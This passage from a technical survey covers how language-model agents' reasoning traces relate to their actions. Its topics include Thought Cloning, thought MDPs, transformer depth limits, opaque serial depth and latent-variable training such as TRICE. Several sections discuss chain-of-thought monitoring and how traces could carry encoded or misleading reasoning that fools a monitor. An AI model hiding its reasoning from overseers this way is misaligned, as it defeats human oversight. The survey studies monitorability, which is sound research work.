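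Jia and colleagues checked the shortcut on science questions with an added hint, using only cases where the hint changed the answer. Four language models judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence. They found an acknowledgement in 89.4% of traces from Qwen3-8B and 54.3% from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, but the shortcut indicated that the second model depended more on its trace. Jia and colleagues consider the shortcut unreliable on its own for comparing models. The judging method may partly explain the disagreement, since the judges scored whether a trace mentions the hint, and an unmentioned hint can still affect the answer through the text. A different estimate, based on how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token's representation, ranked the models as the judges did.

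### One network or two components

Most agents have only one network, although writing two factors suggests two mechanisms. The survey gives both factors the same parameters. Auton has separate symbols, θ and φ, but Cao and colleagues remark that one language model can serve as both policies, with the software imposing the split. When the same network writes the trace and the command, the factors differ only in the text that precedes them and in what the software does with the output.

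Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Policy Optimization*, include a space of traces in their POMDP but write a single joint policy that outputs the pair (z, a). In their final system, the model writes a long trace, a short summary of its plan, and then an action, and later steps keep only the summary. The chain rule would divide this output into three factors, but one network produces all of it, so the number of factors reflects the output format and doesn't indicate the number of mechanisms.

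Thought Cloning is an example of a real architectural split. Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, extended behavioural cloning, in which an agent learns to predict what a demonstrator did in each situation. Their agent also learns to predict what the demonstrator was thinking. It has a Thought Generator, which writes a short thought at each step, and an Action Generator, which reads that thought and chooses a move. Each has its own weights. With g for the mission, training minimises

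−Σₜ [ α log π_reason(zₜ | g, o₁…oₜ, z₁…zₜ₋₁) + log π_exec(aₜ | g, o₁…oₜ, zₜ) ]

With α = 1, this would be the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated thoughts and actions under a factorised policy. Hu and Clune set α to 2, which gives the thoughts extra weight.

In the second term, the Action Generator still receives the mission and every observation so far. It lacks only the earlier thoughts. The mission and observations can therefore influence the action directly, even though the two components are separate.

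Hu and Clune tested the method in BabyAI, a simulated grid of nine rooms. The agent sees only the 7 × 7 cells in front of it and must carry out missions such as putting a key next to a ball. Hu and Clune created synthetic training thoughts by translating the internal plans of BabyAI's hand-coded solver into sentences such as "open red door to explore". They generated a million episodes this way, with occasional random thoughts and moves as noise. Early in training, the Action Generator received the solver's thoughts as input. The share of thoughts from the Thought Generator then rose gradually to 100%.

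| Agent | Parameters (millions) | Episodes (millions) | Success on unseen environments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 20.6 | 1 | 91.2 |
| Behavioural cloning, larger network | 83.9 | 1 | 91.9 |
| Behavioural cloning, larger network and more data | 83.9 | 2 | 92.7 |
| Thought Cloning architecture, no training on thoughts | 82.5 | 1 | 65.5 |
| Thought Cloning | 82.5 | 1 | 96.2 |

The agent in the fourth row resembles one with a hidden plan, because its Thought Generator passes on a vector instead of words and the agent learns only from whether the final action matches the demonstration. It did much worse than plain behavioural cloning, and its results varied widely over the five runs (a standard deviation of 12.4 points). Giving the agent a place for a plan was not enough for it to learn a useful one.

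Separate weights make the comparison with behavioural cloning more informative than it would be in a single network. When one network learns to write thoughts, its actions may improve because training changed weights that both outputs share, even if the actions don't depend on the thoughts. In Thought Cloning, the loss on thoughts trains the Thought Generator, so any benefit to the actions should come through the thoughts that the Action Generator takes as input. The gain of about four points over the larger behavioural cloning network is thus some evidence that the actions depend on the thoughts. It isn't conclusive, because the standard behavioural cloning agent trained with a lower learning rate and larger batches.

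Hu and Clune found stronger evidence by replacing the agent's thoughts with the solver's and leaving the Action Generator as it was. On missions much longer or more complex than those in training, the agent's success rate fell when it used its own thoughts but was close to perfect in almost all environments when it used the solver's, so the actions must respond to the thoughts. The test doesn't show what the Action Generator would do with a fluent thought that contradicted the mission, but an episode from an early version of the agent hints that it might follow the thought. That version had trained only on correct thoughts, and it kept the mistaken thought of picking up a blue box from step 53 until the run ended at step 2,880. Hu and Clune describe the agent as following the thought throughout.

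Two of their other results are more about whether thoughts predict actions than whether actions depend on thoughts. The agent almost always named actions such as picking up an object in its thoughts before taking them, including in unfamiliar environments. But both components receive the mission and the observations, so their outputs could agree even if the Action Generator's output depended little on the thought, as in the last row of the table of five agents. Hu and Clune also halted the agent whenever a thought named a forbidden action, such as touching a red object, which prevented nearly all such actions. This kind of monitoring works as long as thoughts predict actions, whatever the reason, but steering an agent by changing its thoughts requires its actions to depend on them.

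Thought Cloning could not have closed the direct path completely, because its thoughts are too brief. In one training episode, the thought "open grey door to explore" covers 67 consecutive moves. The thought gives the goal, but each move depends on where the agent is, which it learns from the observations. Hu and Clune could have given the Action Generator the observations but not the mission, so that the mission influenced the moves only through the thoughts. They acknowledge that other choices of inputs are possible.

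## Thought Markov decision processes and the limits of one forward pass

Two-part policies attach a thought to every step, so we can't use them to explain why an agent would choose to use a step to think. Researchers encountered this choice long before language models, in agents that could not see everything they needed to know. In *Learning Policies with External Memory* (around 2000), Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling gave a simple agent memory bits that it could set and clear, and included those bits in its input.

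In one of their tasks, a cart drives back and forth between an unloading point on the left and a loading point on the right. It can't see whether it is loaded, so the places in between look the same in both directions, and it needs memory to choose which way to drive. One bit is enough. The cart sets the bit at the unloading point and drives right while the bit is set. At the loading point, it clears the bit and drives left.

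Peshkin and colleagues describe two ways to add such memory. The first gives the agent extra actions that each change one memory bit and take their own time step, as a thought does in ReAct. The second makes every output combine a move with a setting for all the bits, which resembles the two-part policy but doubles the number of actions for each bit. They usually preferred the first because it needs fewer actions. However, each memory action uses up a time step, which lowers the discounted reward, and they suggest correcting for this by not discounting memory actions.

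Aberdeen and Baxter (2002), in *Scaling Internal-State Policy-Gradient Methods for POMDPs*, gave memory updates and environment actions separate parameters:

π(z′, a | z, o) = π_reason(z′ | z, o; φ) · π_exec(a | z′, o; θ)

Here z is one of a finite set of internal states rather than text. The direct path carries only the latest observation, so information from earlier observations can affect the action only through z′.

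This controller can fail to learn any use for its memory. Aberdeen and Baxter prove that if the next internal state does not depend on the current one, and the action does not depend on the internal state, then the gradient of the average reward with respect to φ is zero. Training then does not adjust the memory. Small random starting values come close to this condition. To address this, they let each internal state lead to only a few others, so that different histories produce different paths through the memory.

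### The thought MDP

In both designs, an internal action stores information that the agent would otherwise lose. The agent in Hanna and Corrado's *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) doesn't need this storage because it sees the whole state of its environment at every step. A thought can therefore help only by changing which action the policy selects.

A *thought MDP* starts from an ordinary MDP with environment states x, environment actions a, a reward r(x, a) and a discount factor γ. It adds a set of thought states z, a set of thought actions c, and a rule for how thought actions change the thought state. The policy π(x, z) takes both states as input and outputs either an environment action or a thought action.

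| Output | Environment state | Thought state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment action a | Changes by the environment's rule | Stays at z | r(x, a) |
| Thought action c | Stays at x | Becomes z′ | 0 |

Hanna and Corrado make three assumptions:

1. Thought transitions are deterministic, so x, z and c together fix z′.
2. Rewards are never negative. Otherwise an agent might keep thinking just to put off a penalty.
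3. From every state, some policy has a chance of reaching a positive reward. Otherwise there would be states in which the agent had no reason to prefer acting to thinking.

Thought Markov decision processes also discount thinking and acting steps equally, and in them the environment waits while the agent thinks. This second assumption is reasonable for a board game but not for driving.

To apply the model to language, Hanna and Corrado sort tokens by whether they affect how someone evaluates the response. Those that affect the evaluation are environment actions, and together with the prompt they form x. The rest are thought actions, and z is the reasoning trace so far. Appending a token to a text is deterministic, which satisfies the first assumption. Other parts of the model fit language less closely. For example, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 received extra reward in training for properly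 closing its thinking blocks, so some of its thought tokens affected the reward directly.

### Why an optimal policy never thinks

In a thought MDP, no optimal policy ever takes a thought action. The proof is by contradiction.

Suppose that an optimal policy does think in some pair (x, z). It can't think forever, because it would then earn nothing, and the third assumption guarantees that it could earn something. So after k thoughts it reaches a thought state z* in which it takes an environment action. Write v(x, z) for the expected discounted reward from (x, z) onwards. The thoughts earn nothing and delay everything that follows by k steps, so

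v(x, z) = γᵏ · v(x, z*) < v(x, z*)

But the environment's transitions and rewards don't depend on the thought state. From z, the agent could immediately take the environment actions that it would have taken after reaching z*, skip any later thoughts as well, and collect at least v(x, z*). The policy was therefore not optimal. (The copied plan may require keeping track of the skipped thoughts, but an MDP always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.)

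The proof requires a discount factor below 1. If thoughts carried no penalty, as with the undiscounted memory actions that Peshkin and colleagues suggest, an optimal policy could include any number of useless thoughts.

### Why training can select thoughts anyway

A policy in training is not yet optimal, and thinking can improve it. Hanna and Corrado analyse policy iteration, a procedure that alternates between two steps. The first calculates the value v of the current policy in every state. The second, policy improvement, looks at each state separately and switches to the output with the highest value, on the assumption that the old policy takes over afterwards. The two kinds of output have the values

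q(x, z, a) = r(x, a) + γ · E[v(x′, z)]

q(x, z, c) = γ · v(x, z′)

where E[·] is the average over possible next states x′. Suppose the old policy acted in (x, z), and policy improvement replaces that action with a thought. Then γ · v(x, z′) exceeds the value of every environment action, including the old one, whose value is v(x, z). It follows that v(x, z′) > v(x, z). In words, improvement selects a thought only if the existing policy already does better from the new thought state than from the old one.

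For example, an agent in a corridor earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal at the right-hand end, which ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. The initial policy always moves right in thought state z₁ and left in z₀. One thought switches the agent from z₀ to z₁. The agent starts in z₀, three moves from the goal.

Under the good sub-policy for z₁, the reward arrives on the third step and is worth 0.9² = 0.81. Thinking first delays the reward by one step, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Acting under the bad sub-policy is worth 0. A single move to the right is also worth 0, because the old policy would then send the agent left again. Thinking is worth more because the thought state persists, so one thought corrects every later move.

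The table follows policy improvement in the bad thought state z₀.

| Moves from the goal | Thinking | Moving right, round 1 | Moving right, round 2 | Moving right, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 |

In round 1, the agent learns to think unless it is next to the goal. In round 2, it already makes a good move from one step away, so it no longer needs to think first from two steps away. The improvement spreads outwards by one position per round, and by round 3 the agent goes straight to the goal from everywhere. Hanna and Corrado show the same pattern in a corridor with ten positions. After four rounds, the agent moved directly when near the goal and still thought first when far away, and after ten rounds it had stopped thinking.

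The first row also shows that the theorem's condition is necessary but not sufficient. When the agent is one move from the goal, z₁ is much better than z₀ under the initial policy (1 versus 0), but moving right is still better than thinking.

If the software deleted each thought after the next move, as Qwen3's default format does with earlier reasoning, the agent would have to think before every move. The reward would then come on the sixth step and be worth about 0.59, which is still better than 0.

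An agent can also benefit from several thoughts in a row. By a corollary, if policy improvement selects two consecutive thoughts, each leads to a thought state with a higher value than the one before it. The agent stops thinking when another thought would raise the value too little to make up for the delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a thought has to raise the value by more than about 11%.

Thinking emerges in a thought MDP only if the initial policy's actions already depend on the thought state. If the policy ignores the thought state, then v(x, z′) = v(x, z) for every thought, and policy improvement never selects one. Aberdeen and Baxter had found the same obstacle in their controllers. A thought MDP therefore does not explain how actions come to depend on thoughts.

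Suppose that an agent exploring at random has at least a 0.1% chance of finding the goal from z₀, at least a 20% chance from z₁, and at least a 5% chance of switching from z₀ to z₁ by thinking. Thinking then raises its guaranteed minimum chance of finding the goal from 0.1% to 1%. Hanna and Corrado prove that in such cases thought actions reduce an upper bound on the effective horizon, a measure of how hard a task is to learn by trial and error.

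### Two experiments

To test whether language models start out in the right condition, Hanna and Corrado gave eleven small open models 1,000 sums of five four-digit numbers, each prompted in two ways. The first prompt gave only the sum, such as 5709 + 2890 + 4937 + 6482 + 6850. The second also included the partial sums 8599, 13536 and 20018, leaving only 20018 + 6850 to compute. No model scored above 7.2% with the first prompt, but every model improved with the second, scoring between 28.5% (Tulu-2-7B) and 96.1% (Qwen2.5-7B).

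The comparison changes z while holding the question constant, so it shows that the answers depend on the text. But the researchers wrote the partial sums themselves, all of them correct, which left the models only one addition to do. The experiment therefore shows that a good thought state is valuable, but not that these models would reach it on their own. Hanna and Corrado also write that their theorem predicts that reinforcement learning would lead such models to think, but it supports only the converse, that if improvement selects a thought, the thought state must have been worth reaching.

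Their second experiment trained an agent in a 5 × 5 grid. The agent could move or output one of the letters A, B and C, which had no effect on the grid. The researchers first trained a small transformer to imitate a player that repeatedly picked A or B at random. The player headed for the lower right corner after picking A and for the upper left after picking B. They then used reinforcement learning to teach the agent a new task, C, which was to visit the lower right corner and then the upper left, with a reward of 1 for success.

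The pretrained agent learned the task much faster when it could output letters. At first about 30% of its outputs were letters, and the share settled at about 15%, or roughly two per episode. One trained agent wrote A, went to the lower right corner, wrote B, and went to the upper left. Agents without pretraining never learned the task, whether or not they could output letters.

Before any training on the new task, Hanna and Corrado also forced the pretrained model to output A at the start and B when it reached the first corner. This raised its success rate, so its moves depended on the letters. A pretrained agent that could not output letters also began to learn the task, though more slowly, apparently because two or three downward moves in a row had much the same effect as writing A. Those moves changed the environment, but they also worked as thoughts because they were part of the history.

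The trained agent still used about two letters per episode, although an optimal policy would use none. It may not have finished learning. For larger problems, there is another possible reason, which the thought MDP leaves out.

### What one forward pass can compute

The proof that an optimal policy never thinks assumes that the agent can immediately take any action it could take after thinking. This is true if the policy can be any function, such as a table with an entry for each pair of states. In a language model, an action that follows 1,000 tokens of reasoning takes more than 1,000 runs of the network to produce, and there may be no setting of the weights that produces the same action in one run.

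One run of the network, or *forward pass*, produces one token. Most language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. Each layer does many calculations in parallel but can use only the results of the layers below it. A result from the top layer becomes available to the bottom layers only when the model writes a token and reads it back in.

Complexity theory describes this limit in terms of circuits. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve with a number of gates that grows polynomially with the input's length. Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a reasoning trace inside TC⁰. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes how the set of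 problems a transformer can solve changes with the number of tokens it may write before answering an input of length n.

| Reasoning tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need memory of about log n; no known problem benefits |
| About n | Among others, every problem that a finite-state machine can solve |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

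A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Suppose background events shuffle the names of five files n times, and the agent must say which file now has which name. There are 120 possible arrangements, so a machine with 120 states can follow the shuffles. A transformer can follow them by writing down the arrangement after each shuffle, which takes about n tokens. If TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹, as most complexity theorists believe, no fixed transformer can solve the problem for every n without writing intermediate tokens. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) lists evaluating arithmetic expressions as another problem of this kind.

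The original lock task is much easier. If only toggles matter, whether a file is locked depends on whether the number of toggles is odd or even, which a network can compute in parallel. An agent that makes mistakes on this task without reasoning is therefore failing at something a transformer could in principle do in one pass.

The limits assume that the network's numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. The positive results for linear and polynomial traces also assume a slightly generalised form of normalisation and an idealised form of attention, in which each position averages equally over the positions it selects and cannot attend to itself. These positive results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

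*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assumes a fixed number of bits of precision, which is closer to real hardware. Without reasoning tokens, such transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class without majority gates, and a logarithmic number of tokens does not change this. With T reasoning tokens, and internal vectors whose size grows with log n, they can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve.

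Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four tasks: modular addition, composing permutations (the file-shuffling problem), repeated squaring, and evaluating a circuit. Modular addition includes the odd-or-even problem, for which a single layer was enough. On the other three tasks, transformers that answered directly needed very many layers or failed completely, while those that wrote intermediate steps succeeded once the number of layers exceeded a small minimum.

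A limit on each pass changes what is optimal in a thought MDP. Suppose a network can't follow ten shuffles in one pass and can only guess among the 120 arrangements, with a reward of 1 for naming the right one. Guessing immediately has an expected return of 1/120, or about 0.008. Writing ten thoughts and then answering correctly has a discounted return of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The best policy available to this network therefore includes thoughts, and training to maximize return doesn't favor removing them. The earlier proof fails here because the network can't take the later action immediately without the computation done in the thoughts.

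### Opaque serial depth

The circuit results describe how difficulty grows with input length, so they give no number for a particular model. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a measure that gives one. They write the model's whole computation as a circuit of simple operations with at most two inputs each, and mark some points as interpretable, usually the tokens. The *opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest path that does not pass through an interpretable point. Because many circuits compute the same function, the definition uses the shallowest one of reasonable size.

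Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit, but the depth of any correct circuit is an upper bound on the minimum depth. Adding n numbers in pairs, for instance, takes about log₂ n rounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models processing a text of T tokens, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds ranging from 4,370 + 8 log₂ T for the smallest model to 11,322 + 20 log₂ T for the largest. At each model's maximum text length, these come to 4,490 and 11,662.

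If the largest model writes 1,000 tokens before it acts, the action can depend on a chain of more than 11 million operations, with at most 11,662 between one token and the next.

The formulas also apply to *filler tokens*, such as a row of dots in place of reasoning. Dots fixed in advance don't carry results from one pass to the next, so they only make the input longer. In the smallest Gemma model, doubling the length of the text adds 8 operations to a depth of more than 4,000. By the same reasoning, a transformer with a polynomial number of dots is still in TC⁰. Dots do let the network calculate at more positions in parallel, which might help with some problems. Mouseli and Moayedi cite earlier findings that filler can sometimes replace the content of reasoning, though it did not in their own file-system agents.

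Other designs allow much longer hidden computations. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the size of the internal vectors, T the total number of tokens, and R the number of reasoning steps.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows with |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent layers, which pass a vector from each token to the next | (L + T) × log D |
| Reasoning in vectors instead of tokens | L × R × (log T + log D) |
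| Memory that keeps activations between queries | No limit in these terms |

The third row assumes that nobody can read the vectors. The last three designs carry hidden vectors forward, so replacing the text is no longer a clean intervention in them.

Much depends on which points count as interpretable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a rule that a developer can apply before training. A token counts if the model first learned to produce it by imitating text or other material that people can understand, if its set of possible outputs has not since grown beyond that material, and if nobody has modified the model to treat its tokens as another kind of data. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of size d and a text of S tokens, the depth is then roughly

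L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

A model with 60 layers, vectors of size 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 5,160. Sheffield and colleagues found no open reasoning model with a depth above 17,000, and found that depth had grown little in recent years until Kimi-K3. Reasoning in vectors instead of tokens would multiply the depth by the number of reasoning steps. A looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly, multiplies it by the number of loops.

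The depth of closed models is less certain. Sheffield and colleagues cite OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. They note that Astra's reasoning is much harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. They consider greater depth a possible cause, but the evidence is inconclusive.

### When written steps are necessary

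We can use these limits to prove that an action depends on the reasoning trace. Suppose that finding the correct action from the history h takes more serial computation than one pass allows, but the agent always gets it right. The final pass receives both h and the trace z. If its output did not depend on z, it would compute the correct action from h alone in one pass, which we assumed is impossible. So for at least some histories, a different trace would lead to a different action.

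The argument requires that the computation cannot happen elsewhere. A tool might do it, or the history might already contain the result from earlier reasoning. A command several tokens long also gives the network a few extra forward passes. The argument doesn't establish full mediation either, because the final pass can still use the history directly.

Many actions, such as opening a file or following a hint in the prompt, take so little serial computation that an agent can choose them without writing out any steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that long-range planning can take more, since under standard conjectures shallow circuits can't solve planning problems in general. An agent might therefore choose a goal within one forward pass but have to write out how to reach it. The theory gives no practical threshold for when written steps become necessary, because a depth of several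 thousand operations may be enough for a short task.

Even when written steps are necessary, their wording need not be true. An agent could track the locks correctly but swap the words "locked" and "unlocked" in its reasoning. It would write "unlocked" when a file is locked, and on reading "unlocked" it would leave the file alone. Its actions would all be correct, and if the task were deep enough, it would need the trace to complete it. But anyone who took the trace literally would be wrong about every lock. The computation only requires that the tokens encode the intermediate results in a form the network can read.

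The depth measures do not detect such a code. Sheffield and colleagues designed their measure to stay the same if reasoning becomes garbled during training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that transformers can hide a computation in ordinary-looking text, and they expect that enough fine-tuning would teach a model to do this.

The reason to expect ordinary meanings is instead that a model first learns to predict text written by people, which gives it an incentive to use words as they do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this argument weaker for models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning on reasoning, because that training rewards a trace for leading to correct answers, whether or not a person can follow it. They also cite stress tests in which models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor when they had to write out their reasoning to do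 a task well.

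## Reasoning as a latent variable between question and answer

Training data often pair questions with correct answers but leave out the steps between them. In statistics, an unrecorded quantity that helps to explain the data is a *latent variable*. Several methods for teaching models to reason treat the reasoning trace z this way, with the question as the history h and the final answer as the environment action a. The probability of an answer is then a sum over every trace the model could write:

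p(a | h) = Σ_z p(z | h) · p(a | h, z)

Each term is easy to compute, because the network outputs the probability of any given text, but there are too many terms to add up. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible traces of 100 tokens.

Suppose instead that a model can write only three traces for the question "What is 17 × 6?". The probabilities below are made up.

| Trace | Probability of writing it | Probability of then answering correctly | Product | Posterior |
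|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 20 × 6, minus 3 × 6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| B: 10 × 6, plus 7 × 6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| C: 17 + 6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | – | 0.57 | 1 |

The model answers correctly with probability 0.57. The *posterior* is the probability of each trace given that the answer was correct, and it follows from Bayes' rule:

p(z | h, a) = p(z | h) · p(a | h, z) / p(a | h)

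The *prior*, p(z | h), is the distribution of the traces that the model writes before it answers.

A standard way to train a model with a latent variable is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between drawing traces from the posterior (the E-step) and training the model to write them (the M-step). In the example, one perfect round changes the prior to 0.53, 0.47 and 0. If the middle column stays the same, the chance of a correct answer rises to 0.69, and a second round raises it to 0.75. The probability of trace A falls slowly because half of its answers are correct.

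For a real model, the posterior is as hard to compute as the sum, because the sum is its denominator. It is also hard to sample from, as Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) point out in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*. Sampling a trace from the posterior one token at a time requires computing, at every token, how likely the possible continuations are to end in the correct answer.

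The sum, like the chain rule, holds for any joint distribution, so it doesn't imply that the answer depends on the trace. If the model answered correctly 57% of the time whatever trace it wrote, the sum would still be 57%, but the posterior over traces would equal the prior, so EM would not change how the model writes traces. Aberdeen and Baxter, and later Hanna and Corrado, found the same obstacle in agents whose actions don't depend on their internal state.

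### Whether the answer term includes the question

The general answer term p(a | h, z) leaves the direct path open, but some methods use a narrower term.

*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman et al., 2023) describes TRICE, a training method in which the trace fully determines the answer. The trace includes its own conclusion, and software reads the answer from a closing phrase such as "The answer is (a)". The answer term becomes c(z, a), which is 1 if trace z ends in answer a and 0 otherwise. Phan and colleagues argue that a good trace should leave no doubt about the answer, but they also give a version of the method for cases where the trace doesn't fully determine it.

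Hu and colleagues keep the general term, p(a | h, z), and compute it with a language model that reads both the question and the trace. In *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025) are inconsistent about whether the answer term includes the question. They define their models by p(z | h) · p(a | z), which omits it, but the likelihood they write next contains p(a | h, z), and their posterior formula omits the question again.

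| Method | Answer term | Assumes full mediation? | Does the system enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRICE | c(z, a) | Yes | Yes, because software reads the answer from the trace |
| Amortised inference (Hu and colleagues) | p(a \| h, z) | No | – |
| EM with rejection sampling (Yao and colleagues) | p(a \| z) or p(a \| h, z) | In one version | No, because the model can still read the question |

TRICE achieves full mediation by putting the answer inside the trace. To see what this leaves open, divide the trace into its reasoning steps s and its final line f:

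p(z | h) = p(s | h) · p(f | h, s)

The network still has the question in its context when it writes the final line f, so f can come straight from the question, and the steps may have no effect on it. Full mediation by the whole trace therefore doesn't imply that the reasoning determines the answer.

Leaving the question out of p(a | z) makes little difference to training in Yao and colleagues' method, because the software keeps or discards each complete response according to whether its answer is correct. But the network they train still has the question as input when it writes its answer, so p(a | z) would describe it only if they hid the question at that step. A strict chain of reasoning steps, such as one proposed for driving, would need a similar restriction.

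### Sampling and updating in TRICE

TRICE maximises the average of log p(a | h) over the training questions. Its gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises this quantity fastest, is

∇ log p(a | h) = Σ_z p(z | h, a) · ∇ log p(z | h)

Training should make each trace more likely in proportion to its posterior probability. The answer term adds nothing to the gradient because c(z, a) doesn't depend on the model's parameters.

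One way to draw from the posterior is *rejection sampling*, in which the model writes many traces and software discards those with wrong answers. In the multiplication example, about 57 of 100 attempts would survive, 30 with trace A and 27 with trace B, which are the posterior proportions. This is wasteful for hard questions, where nearly every attempt fails. TRICE spreads the work over the whole of training by storing one trace per question:

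1. A prompted model writes an initial trace for each question, and the prompt may include the correct answer.
2. For each question in a batch, the current model writes a new trace without seeing the answer.
3. If the new trace ends in the correct answer, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise the stored trace remains.
4. The update makes the stored traces more likely, skipping any question that still has no correct trace.
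5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat with the next batch.

This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples from a difficult distribution through repeated random replacements. A new correct trace takes 1/p(a | h) attempts on average, which is fewer than two if the model gets the question right 57% of the time, but 100 if it gets it right 1% of the time. Until one is found, the stored trace goes out of date, which biases the gradient if the model is changing quickly.

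With a refinement, the model also learns from wrong traces. The refined update subtracts β times the gradient for the new trace, where β is the share of new traces that are correct, estimated from the other questions in the batch. This leaves the average update unchanged, because the gradient of log p(z | h) averages to zero over the model's own samples. If β is 0.9, a correct new trace gets only 0.1 of its usual weight. When the new trace is wrong, the stored trace gets full weight and the update lowers the probability of the wrong trace with weight 0.9. The random variation in the updates shrinks towards zero as the model approaches perfect accuracy.

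Phan and colleagues tested TRICE on PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model. They trained only a sequence of vectors placed before the prompt and left the network's weights unchanged. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 27 varied reasoning tasks, and GSM8K contains grade-school maths problems. STaR, an earlier method, trains repeatedly on a batch of the model's own successful traces.

| Training method | BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy (%) | GSM8K, accuracy (%) |
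|---|---|---|
| Answers only, no reasoning | 70.4 | 19.4 |
| Human-written traces | – | 58.6 |
| STaR | 62.0 | 53.5 |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6 | 77.9 |
| TRICE without the refinement | 67.8 | 72.8 |
| TRICE | 72.8 | 74.7 |
| TRICE, starting from human-written examples | 76.7 | 77.7 |

Phan and colleagues conclude that TRICE outperforms rejection sampling, but on GSM8K rejection sampling did slightly better than every version of TRICE.

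Reasoning helped much more on GSM8K than on BIG-Bench Hard. TRICE beat training on answers alone by 55 points on GSM8K and by about two on BIG-Bench Hard when it started without human-written examples. The large gain fits the theory that a model may have to write out a long calculation. But Phan and colleagues scored only the answers and noticed that some correct ones came from bad reasoning, so the gain doesn't show how closely the answers follow the steps.

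### The same gradient as a reward for internal actions

TRICE's objective is closely related to reinforcement learning with internal actions. Suppose that software gives a reward of 1 if the trace ends in the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is the probability of a correct answer:

J = Σ_z p(z | h) · c(z, a) = p(a | h)

Since ∇p(z | h) = p(z | h) · ∇ log p(z | h), the gradient of the expected reward is

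∇J = Σ_z p(z | h) · c(z, a) · ∇ log p(z | h)

  = p(a | h) · Σ_z p(z | h, a) · ∇ log p(z | h)

  = p(a | h) · ∇ log p(a | h)

The first line is the standard policy gradient, which treats each token of the trace as an action and gives all the tokens of a successful trace equal credit. The second line applies Bayes' rule, and the third substitutes TRICE's gradient. For a single question, the latent-variable method and the reward therefore change the parameters in the same direction. (The final line of the trace is strictly an environment action, because the reward depends on it directly. Only the steps before it are internal.)

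The factor p(a | h) matters when a model trains on several questions. Suppose it writes 100 traces for each of two questions, and 57 are correct for the easy question and 1 for the hard one. The reward gradient gives all 58 correct traces the same weight, so the easy question has most of the influence. The likelihood gradient averages the correct traces for each question separately, so both questions count equally.

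Phan and colleagues argue that a model trained on the reward gradient may stop learning from questions it can't yet solve. They interpret STaR as approximating this gradient. By the end of training, STaR had no correct trace for about 8% of the BIG-Bench Hard training questions and 20% of those in GSM8K, compared with about 1% for TRICE.

With the likelihood gradient, a hard question's full weight may fall on a single trace that happened to reach the correct answer. Yao and colleagues address this by varying how many traces the model writes for each question, based on the question's success rate and the size of its gradients. They report that training converged two to four times faster than when every question got the same number of traces.

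The equivalence also requires a known correct answer. An agent working in a file system may take twenty commands to finish a job, and many other sequences might also have worked. Training then can't raise the likelihood of a single correct command at each step, because there isn't one, but it can still reward the agent for finishing the job.

Neither gradient shows that the steps affect the answer. If the final line does not depend on the steps, their share of the gradient averages to zero, though individual updates still change them at random.

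### Traces written with the answer in view

A trace sampled from the posterior depends on the answer, whereas a working agent has to write its trace before it has the answer. The exact posterior uses the answer only to reweight traces that the model might have written anyway, so it still includes unreliable reasoning. In the example, trace A has 53% of the posterior probability, although it leads to a wrong answer half the time.

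A model that is given the answer and asked for the reasoning can produce traces it would almost never write without the answer. Phan and colleagues tried training a trace generator that received both the question and the correct answer, but it sometimes collapsed to writing empty traces. With careful tuning, it wrote much the same steps as the model did without the answer, then added the correct answer whether or not the steps led to it.

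They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence between the generator and the ordinary model was about 0.61 nats (a unit of information) for the steps and 42.5 nats for the final answer section. Knowing the answer had therefore barely affected the reasoning, yet TRICE's rule would accept all of these traces. Yao and colleagues saw similar behaviour in preliminary experiments, where models that had seen the answer often wrote wrong steps but still gave the correct answer.

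### Amortised sampling

Hu and colleagues instead train a copy of the language model to sample traces according to their posterior probabilities. The sampling is *amortised*, since the heavy computation happens once, during training, and the copy can then write traces for new questions with no more computation than ordinary generation.

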